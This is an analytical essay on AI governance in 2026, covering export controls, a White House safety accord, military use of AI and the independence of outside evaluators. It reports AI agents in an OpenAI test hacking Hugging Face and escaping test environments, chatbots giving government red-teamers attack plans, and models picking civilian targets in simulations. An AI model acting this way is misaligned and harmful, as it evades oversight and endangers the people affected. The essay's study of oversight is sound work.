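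Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued on June 23, arguing that no statute authorized the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again by July 1. Anthropic obeyed the letter, although according to Sacks it had refused the government's request. It could have sued as Legion did, but few companies would defy the Commerce Department by continuing to export while they waited for a judge to rule.

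Anthropic also had to make promises to get its models back. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". The last promise matters most because at the beginning of June Anthropic could choose whether to involve the government in a release, and by the end of the month it had promised to.

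CEPA, a foreign policy institute, found that the 18-day shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. If Sacks is right about the cyber weapon, the shutdown may have been justified despite this harm, and the government deserves credit for acting within a day, but nobody outside the dispute can tell whether he is right.

### Licensing without a licensing law

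Rinehart calls the new arrangement "an ad hoc licensing regime", and Conner calls it a licensing system in fact if not in name. Their case rests on what the government has shown it can do, rather than on any single document. Every developer saw it get a model withdrawn in hours with a letter that explained very little. A sensible developer will therefore want the government's approval before releasing anything powerful, whether or not the law requires it, which makes that approval a license in practice.

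An example with invented numbers shows why a voluntary request can be hard to refuse. Suppose that waiting 30 days for a review costs a developer $100 million, and that a shutdown would cost it $2 billion. A developer that cares only about money should wait if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 5 percentage points, since 5% of $2 billion is $100 million. Even without a threat, a little uncertainty about how the government would respond to a refusal can be enough to make the developer wait.

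The argument rests on few cases, though. Anthropic was already feuding with the administration, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. A developer on better terms with the White House might conclude that its models would not be restricted. Such selective controls would weaken the claim that all developers now need a license, but they would be worse than licensing, because a model's release would depend partly on who made it.

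An ordinary licensing law also protects the applicant through published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal, and a company that gets its license can rely on it. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI got none of these protections in return for limiting GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported at the end of June that some people in the industry were longing for the sort of regulation President Biden had favored. Only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous models. He wanted that power to come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", which he did not get.

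The system is also narrower than the word "licensing" suggests, because it covers only releases. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 8, a week after Anthropic's models came back, and the agents responsible were taking part in an internal OpenAI test. Although the government had just shown it could get a public model switched off worldwide, it had no say in whether OpenAI ran that test or how securely.

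### Chips and emergencies

Chip controls could in principle reach further than a review before release, since developers cannot train large models without chips. The US government has used these controls against Chinese developers but not its own. The Biden administration briefly extended export controls to model weights, but Trump rescinded that rule when he returned to office. Enforcement is also uneven. Kornbluh complains that the Commerce Department failed to act for a year on a case concerning a company called Megaspeed.

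Neither kind of control does much once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has also left the U.S. federal government little room to regulate such models.

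Emergency powers may be one of the government's weaker tools for controlling AI developers, though they sound like the strongest. In February the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under a law on economic emergencies. The major questions doctrine, which was important in the case, requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic importance. Legion relied on the same doctrine in its lawsuit. It also pointed out that the emergency law exempts "informational materials", which might well include what a language model writes. If judges agree, a president would have trouble finding the authority to halt a dangerous training run in an emergency or to shut down a company out of spite.

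### The accord and the threat

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, has no legal force, but it gives some idea of what the administration thinks developers should do. The roughly one-page text asks for "four layers" of controls, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is asked to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. The other two layers are the outside auditor and the independent board committee that the companies promised.

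The list is respectable, and unlike the June order it covers training, but it has weaknesses. Companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, yet three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and none of them had a proven way to prevent it. The directors on Meta's independent committee would owe their seats to Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. However, the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes sue a company that deceives consumers by breaking its public promises, so the accord might be slightly more than "morally binding" if the commission used that power.

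The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start", while Sacks seemed to treat the matter as closed, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026) also notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day the president praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The only binding document Trump issued that day was an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

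The administration has otherwise been open about its dislike of controls. At the signing, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Earlier in September, when developers were discussing a slowdown, Trump threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried it, according to Austin (2026) in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. This is the one clear case of the US government trying to influence the pace of frontier AI, and it wanted faster development.

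The threat has not been very effective so far. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei asked Congress for speed limits. But a six-week delay may be too short to provoke anyone, and a developer planning a year's pause would have to take the threat more seriously.

The accord also affects the antitrust problem, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Austin thinks this looks like a soft waiver of antitrust law but could also be used later to threaten the companies. The morning after the signing, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson revealed that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. Austin's suspicion seems reasonable, because a president's approval does not change the Sherman Act or stop a state or a private company from suing. Companies that cooperated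 in ways the president liked would be fairly safe from his own administration, but they could not count on that safety if they cooperated to slow AI development.

Just Security's essay argues that the administration prefers to govern by discretion, through deals with powerful companies and control over who gets access to what. That preference explains, better than incoherence does, why an administration that opposes regulation also imposed what Rasser calls "the most restrictive action in the history of American AI policy". A law on frontier AI would bind the White House as well as the developers, whereas a secret framework, a letter and a threat on social media leave it free to change its policy.

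### The Pentagon as a customer

The military can influence developers by paying them, but that influence has limits. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic reached a deadlock over the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful" purposes, while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

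The Pentagon could not make Anthropic drop the exceptions, but it penalized the company for keeping them. In March it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. The dispute was also personal. Rasser notes that Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, called Amodei a liar on social media and accused him of having "a god-complex".

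Anthropic sued. The government argued in court that Anthropic's refusal made it an "unacceptable risk" because the company could in theory alter or disable its models during an operation, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026). Rozenshtein considers the supply-chain label legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in mid-June.

The government is right to worry about reliability, because no army wants a weapon that its manufacturer can switch off. Elected officials also have a better claim than Amodei to decide how the country fights. But any company that runs a model on its own servers could switch it off, including the companies the Pentagon still buys from. The Pentagon's solution is to move several companies' models into government-owned computing environments. If that works, a supplier could not disable a model during an operation, even if it objected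 to the war.

Amodei's refusal meant that Anthropic would not sell on the terms the Pentagon wanted. It was not a veto on military policy, since the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. It would have been hard to object if the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude. But the label also put pressure on other companies to drop Anthropic, which looks more like punishing a supplier than replacing one.

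While the dispute was escalating, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Some users responded with a "Cancel ChatGPT" campaign, interest in Claude rose suddenly, and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned. Altman said he "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and admitted that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy". S&P Global sensibly warns against concluding that consumers in general choose their AI on ethical grounds. OpenAI lost some goodwill, but S&P Global does not report that the company stopped supplying the Pentagon.

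A single developer can therefore refuse the military, but it can do little to prevent what it objects to while a rival is willing to help. Its refusal would have much more effect if the other developers kept to the same two exceptions or Congress wrote them into law.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, during this dispute. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help officers find and choose targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

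It is still not clear why. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both could be right, because if an old database listed the school as a military building, the software may have worked as designed and officers may still have trusted its output too much. The Pentagon could clear up much of this by saying what the system recommended, how old its information was and who approved the strike. By November 26, almost nine months after the war began, it had not released its findings.

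Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

Human approval is more reassuring when the person has more time to check each target. At 1,000 targets a day, a single officer would have less than a minute and a half for each. Checking each one for half an hour would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working around the clock. An army can easily find 21 people, so the pace alone doesn't prove that the checks were careless. The claim that "a human makes the final decision" would be true in both cases, but only the half-hour check would offer much protection to a school.

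The models are not yet a reliable safeguard. Kornbluh reports that when Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had leading models choose targets in simulated combat, they picked civilians, ambulances and a real Iranian school. This does not show what happened in Minab, but it is a good reason to give the person in charge more than a minute and a half.

Anthropic's two exceptions rule out uses that alarm the company, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but neither would have prevented the Minab strike. The strike was not domestic surveillance, and a weapon is not fully autonomous if an officer approves the target. The exceptions still allow many uses in which human and model errors could combine with terrible results.

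Amodei, whose company's model the military was reportedly using, could not say whether the model was involved in Minab. The military had the records, whereas in most of the disputes of 2026 the developer had them and the government had to ask for them. Without those records, a developer cannot tell whether a customer is keeping to its terms or learn from its model's mistakes.

### China's controls

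The Chinese government supervises AI developers more formally than the US government does, although American officials who oppose regulation often say that China would never restrain its own developers. China issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. According to an article in Lawfare, every AI service for the public has to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. More than 700 had done so by the end of 2025.

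A Chinese developer has much less room to refuse than Anthropic had. Licensing there is backed by law, and no company could expect to keep a product on the market while it argued with the regulator in court. But formal supervision does not guarantee safety. S&P Global notes that China's new five-year plan requires all generative models to adhere to "core socialist values", so a model can fail the assessment for political reasons unrelated to whether anyone can control it. The assessment also applies to services for the public and, as Lawfare describes it, would not obviously cover an internal test like the one that went wrong at OpenAI.

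The plan directs developers as well as restraining them. It calls for using large models in the main manufacturing industries, linking the country's data centers into a national computing network and ending reliance on foreign technology. The Chinese government therefore has more say than the American one over what its developers build and for whom, though it too seems to want them to go faster.

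On October 16, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and that new open-source exports would get a simpler procedure. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls aimed partly to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

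The draft does not cover foreigners using a model over the internet, which the American letter of June 12 targeted. On that point, China's proposal is clearer and milder than what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic. China wants foreign customers for its models and gains little by cutting them off. Publishing a draft also lets companies see the rule before it takes full effect, which Anthropic could not do.

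The two governments have agreed on at least one safety measure. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. If several hundred American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might reasonably suspect an attack by the American military, and a quick call could prevent a dangerous response.

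But officials can use a hotline to report only the incidents they know about. In July, OpenAI took about a week to realize that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own, so Washington could not have warned Beijing about them any sooner. Neither country can use an incident hotline to learn how fast the other is developing AI, which each would need to know before agreeing to slow down. Kornbluh reports that Trump, speaking in China, said that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. The hotline could therefore help the two countries manage accidents while both continue developing AI, as they intend to do.

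### Referee, customer and competitor

In 2026 the US government had at least three interests in AI companies. It bought their models for its armed forces, wanted them to beat China's developers, and was deciding whether their products were safe. It could still have made the right decisions about safety despite the first two interests. To find out whether those interests affected its decisions, one would ask whether it would have treated another company the same way.

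The June shutdown does poorly on this test. When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models, Hegseth celebrated and took it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to kick the company out "forever". The decision was supposed to be about a jailbreak, but he was speaking as a customer who had fallen out with a supplier. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, and Sacks's account may be accurate. But the government made the decision in private, published no evidence and reportedly planned nothing similar for comparable models, so it has no good way to show that it acted fairly.

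The same people often hold several of these roles. The Commerce Department under Lutnick enforces the export controls and houses the center that tests models. Ferguson is investigating the AI companies, and in October Trump appointed him to a "Super Intelligence Force" that manages the government's relationship with them. Austin quotes an official at Ferguson's commission as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." An investigator with that view may be strict about fraud or harm to children but is unlikely to tell a developer to slow down.

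Governments have had this problem with dangerous technologies before. The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe, and critics complained for years that it put promotion first. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate body, so the people judging a reactor no longer had the job of getting more reactors built.

Mixing the roles also affects what developers tell the government. It depends on them to report escapes, jailbreaks and models that misbehave, and most of that reporting is voluntary. Anthropic lost two models for 18 days after a business partner told a cabinet secretary about a jailbreak. The next developer to find a serious flaw in its own model will have to consider whether it is informing a safety regulator, an important customer or an official who wants it to move faster, and it may decide to say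 less.

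## What makes an outside evaluator independent

If developers may tell the government less than they know, someone else has to inspect them directly. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, and every company that signed the White House accord had promised an external auditor. Nearly everyone called these outsiders independent, but the word is too vague to be much help, because an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on it for every document.

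### Five conditions

Independence depends on access to the evidence, funding that the developer does not control, enough skilled staff, freedom to publish, and the power to compel a change. An evaluator that lacks even one of these may be of little use.

Without access, an evaluator can judge only what the company chooses to show. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a safety organization, had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to work inside developers as an embedded evaluator. But the argument holds for the July incident because, according to OpenAI, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype it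 did not intend to release. A pre-release test would never have covered that model.

An evaluator with full access may still go easy on a company whose fees it depends on. Free computing, a grant from the company's investors or the hope of a job there could have the same effect. An evaluator with plenty of its own money can also miss a problem because it has too few staff or staff without the right skills. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

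Freedom to publish matters because a clean result is less believable when the company could have suppressed a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of a serious flaw and that an evaluator would find the flaw 80% of the time. If the evaluator can publish freely and reports nothing wrong, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17%. If the company can suppress three out of four bad findings and pass them off as clean results, the same report lowers the chance only to 44%, even though the evaluator's work is equally good.

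METR had little freedom over what it published in 2025, when it reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain one of its open models for dangerous purposes. METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its public summary to OpenAI for review and approval. METR also made 17 recommendations, but it had no power to make OpenAI follow them. Without that power, an evaluator can publish a damning report and the company can ignore it. Bad publicity may be enough to change the company's mind, but a company that expects to make billions from a model can tolerate a lot of it. An evaluator does not need the power to enforce its recommendations if someone who reads its reports has it.

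### The August investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working for METR on contract. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back for two more visits, for a total of six days.

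The return visits increased the investigators' collection of transcripts of agents' activity from about 285 to about 1,300. OpenAI had picked out the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators checked that the final set covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine. Fortune (2026) gave it as July 7 to July 13. It formally began on June 26, but METR says almost everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. They could not examine related incidents during training, which went back to May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike,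 to validate key findings of its own investigation, but a hired adviser is a weaker check than an outsider who publishes a separate report.

The investigators had seven questions to answer in that period. Six closely resembled questions that METR had publicly proposed the day before the agreement. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehavior. That question is fair, though OpenAI would be more comfortable blaming the test's design than its own training of the model.

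METR's proposal from the day before, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, called for investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In August, investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but they could not run the main model or investigate how the behavior had arisen in training. OpenAI said it had also locked its own researchers out of that model. METR had conceded that a full investigation might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation established those facts fairly well, but OpenAI has not announced a fuller one to cover what it left out.

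METR took no payment, but its investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because there was too much for them to read themselves. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, and many were several times longer, three people reading full time would have taken about ten years. They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. METR warned that these agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and might have misled the investigators undetected. The three investigators were as well qualified as anyone, but they were too few to meet the staffing condition.

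#### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty snippets, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

The main protection for readers was a statement at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a good device because the investigators could have changed the statement to warn readers if OpenAI had cut something essential and refused to let them describe the cut.

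But METR depends on good relationships with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. OpenAI did not need to threaten anyone, because everyone involved knew it could decline to invite them next time. In a footnote to the same report, the investigators wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions. This honest admission is the best evidence that refusing payment does not make an evaluator independent.

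Critics complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that nobody should call a report independent when the company under investigation could edit it. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, and Platformer pointed out that nobody had required OpenAI to make so much detail public. The critics are right about the terms, but the investigation was probably not a whitewash, because it revealed that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, a figure OpenAI left out of its own report.

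METR staff had faced similar complaints in 2025, after OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR replied that the cuts had not affected the evaluation's conclusions. He thought company review was reasonable for a document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That defense is sensible for a technical evaluation, but it is harder to apply to the August report, which many people treated as the independent account of what had gone wrong.

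### Evaluators inside the company

Two and a half weeks after that report came out, Dario Amodei proposed making such access permanent. He wanted the embedded evaluators to report incidents and to assess both a developer's finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in October that a team from METR had started work and that METR would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

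Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. On paper, this is much better than the August arrangement, which let OpenAI remove almost anything not already public.

The heavy redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration show how much a company can still withhold. According to Bot Mutiny, METR accepted free tokens but no payment for that work, as it did at OpenAI.

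Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two companies announced a major partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients. A firm that earns money by helping its clients use Claude has a reason not to find too much wrong with it.

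#### OpenAI's version

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. Each assessor gets the resources its project needs rather than an employee's access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes they are a first step toward fulfilling the pledge and not a replacement for it.

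Apollo's terms are the clearest. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This helps, but an employee's unfavorable account could still go unpublished if Apollo can't find the same facts in the records.

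METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but criticizing a company that might still buy it would be awkward.

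Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz. The time limit is probably the biggest difference from what Altman promised. A permanent team could notice safeguards weakening over a year, but a team on a four-month project leaves unless OpenAI wants it to stay.

### Karpf and Gyges on embedded evaluators

Karpf had predicted trouble in September, five days after Amodei published his plan. Responding to Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors, he wrote that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and that this kind of monitoring does not work without the threat of heavy fines. He is right that Amodei used the prestige of bank supervision to support a plan that lacks its legal force. Amodei did ask governments to make evaluators mandatory for other companies, but his own company can still end its arrangement.

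Karpf then asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If Anthropic's own investors paid the evaluators similar salaries, the evaluators would depend on those investors. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf concluded that they would either go through a revolving door into the industry or be "utterly outmatched".

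METR can partly answer this objection because it does not need Anthropic's money. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If it spent that only on salaries, it could pay 35 people, roughly its whole staff, $400,000 a year for about five years. But METR cannot match what the companies pay their best engineers, and no salary would stop an evaluator from wanting to work at one of those companies later. A rule against taking a job at a company for a year or two after evaluating it would help more.

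Karpf's next comparison was with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He used it to show that industry captures independent monitors when the government does not enforce the rules, especially when a lot of money is involved. The example supports his point about money better than his point about enforcement. American law already required companies like Enron to have their accounts audited, and an auditor who approved false ones could face penalties. But Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. METR takes no fees, so it avoids Andersen's most obvious conflict of interest, although it too wants to keep its clients happy.

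Last, Karpf objected that AI safety is a very small world. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Even if these people are honest with one another, it is harder to write that a company's safety work is poor when a friend did it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which Karpf cites, Gyges (2026) considers these ties the most serious problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw under the same standard. Gyges also notes that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic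 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR grew out of an organization that Coefficient Giving had funded, and METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving also funded.

Gyges suspects that everyone involved knew the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. If that $10 million is part of the $71 million METR announced, it is about a seventh of the total, so METR could probably survive without it. Gyges is right that the free tokens are worth real money, but METR uses them to study the companies' models, so a shortage would hurt its research more than its finances.

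METR's small size is a bigger problem. METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. Gyges ranks this objection last, but it is arguably the most important, because METR would still have to leave when asked even if it had more funding, ten times the staff and no friends at Anthropic.

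#### What METR can say in reply

METR agrees with some of this criticism. It has said that it did not claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight, and that people should not read its early evaluations that way. After reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, it said that it often had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies give it access and tokens. Gyges also credits METR with candor, which makes the charge that it is "complicit" in a "malicious lie" about bank regulators seem excessive. Amodei's comparison was misleading, but Gyges offers no evidence that he meant to sabotage oversight.

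METR's published work suggests that it is independent, since an evaluator captured by AI developers would probably have criticized them less. METR found weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. It also criticized Anthropic's staff survey and said that the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold for faster research.

Still, these findings are a fairly easy test of METR's independence from Anthropic, because METR's main finding supported what Amodei had been saying for two months, that AI was speeding up dangerously. A harder test would come if METR concluded that Anthropic had broken a safety promise, or that a model worth billions of dollars was not safe to release. Nobody outside the two organizations knows how either would behave.

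Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. METR reported two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds the secrets of several competing developers is an attractive target, so it needs better security if it is given more access.

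### Banks, auditors and crash investigators

Other industries have relied on outside evaluators for much longer, but those evaluators do not meet all five conditions either. The table compares METR's arrangements with three American examples.

| Evaluator | Access | Independent funding | Skilled staff | Freedom to publish | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisor | Yes, by law | Yes. Banks often pay fees but cannot withhold them | Yes, though banks pay better | Mostly no | Yes |
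| Financial auditor | Yes | No, the client pays | Yes | Partly. The auditor publishes an opinion but little of the evidence | Partly. The auditor can refuse to approve the accounts |
| Air accident investigator | Yes, by law | Yes, from Congress | Yes, with technical help from companies | Yes | No |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Partly | Mostly, apart from free credits | Expert but too few | Partly | No |
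| METR at Anthropic, since October | Mostly | Mostly, apart from free tokens | Expert but too few | Mostly, apart from redactions | No |

Bank supervisors have the most power. They can fine a bank, order it to change its practices and remove its executives, but the law keeps most of their findings secret, so the public has to trust the supervisors. Karpf is right that embedded evaluators need legal backing, but bank supervisors have it and do not always use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

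Financial auditors fail the funding condition most clearly, because the company they audit pays them. After Enron, Congress kept this arrangement but banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made them wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client, and created a board to inspect them. AI evaluators could adopt similar rules on outside business and later jobs without waiting for a law, and Accenture's work for Anthropic would be an obvious place to start.

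Air accident investigation is the closest match to what the August team was trying to do. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand records, examine the wreckage and publish its conclusions. It asks manufacturers and airlines for technical help, since they know their aircraft best, but does not let them help write the analysis. The board can recommend fixes but cannot order them, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to turn its recommendations into rules.

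The board also decides who takes part in its investigations. In 2018, it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal car crash for releasing information without its approval, though Tesla said it had already withdrawn. In August 2026, by contrast, the company under investigation chose the dates, agreed on the questions and decided whether the investigators could come back.

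## The case for oversight required by law

OpenAI could set the terms of the August investigation because the investigators were there at its invitation. People who want the law to require oversight are asking for inspectors whom a developer cannot turn away. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer's mistakes can harm people who have no say in its decisions.
2. A developer's incentives lead it to accept more risk than those people would.
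3. A developer can withdraw its voluntary promises when they become costly.
4. A public body can obtain the information and power to do better.

If all four premises are true, oversight should be required by law. Someone could accept the premises about harm, incentives and promises and still oppose regulation, because those premises don't show that a law would solve the problem, and a regulator might do even worse than the companies.

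### Why the companies' own restraint may not be enough

One might argue that AI developers should pay for the harm they do and otherwise be left alone. Almost any business can harm strangers. A bakery's delivery van can run over a pedestrian, for example, but nobody wants a government inspector in every bakery, because the insurer can pay for the damage.

AI could contribute to harm too large for any insurer to cover, such as a pandemic that a terrorist planned with a chatbot's help. Kornbluh reports that in November, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, posed as attackers and got workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each took less than 12 hours. A workable plan is still a long way from a successful attack, but an attack on the grid would also harm people who never agreed to a chatbot's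 terms of service.

A better objection to the claim about incentives than the usual ones is that developers don't receive all the benefits of AI, even though they also don't pay for all the damage it does. If a model helps to find a cure, the patients gain far more than the developer earns. A company in that position might be more cautious than is best for society.

The prospect of medical cures is a good reason to develop AI but a poor reason to rush it. A developer gains more from speed than the public does, because it wants to be first, while patients don't care whose model finds the cure. Most of the benefits would still arrive if a safeguard delayed a model by two months, whereas some of the harms of releasing it without the safeguard would be permanent.

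A statute is harder to abandon than a company's promise. Congress has to vote in public to repeal a statute, while Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new document. Governments do break promises too. Trump reversed President Biden's executive order on AI, and an agency can stop enforcing a rule it dislikes. But a statute also binds every developer at once, so no company has to worry about being the only one to comply. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in his November essay that the defection of a single company could put the public at risk, and that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

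### Whether a public body would do better

The premise about a public body is the most doubtful, and opponents of regulation have at least five objections to it.

#### Expertise

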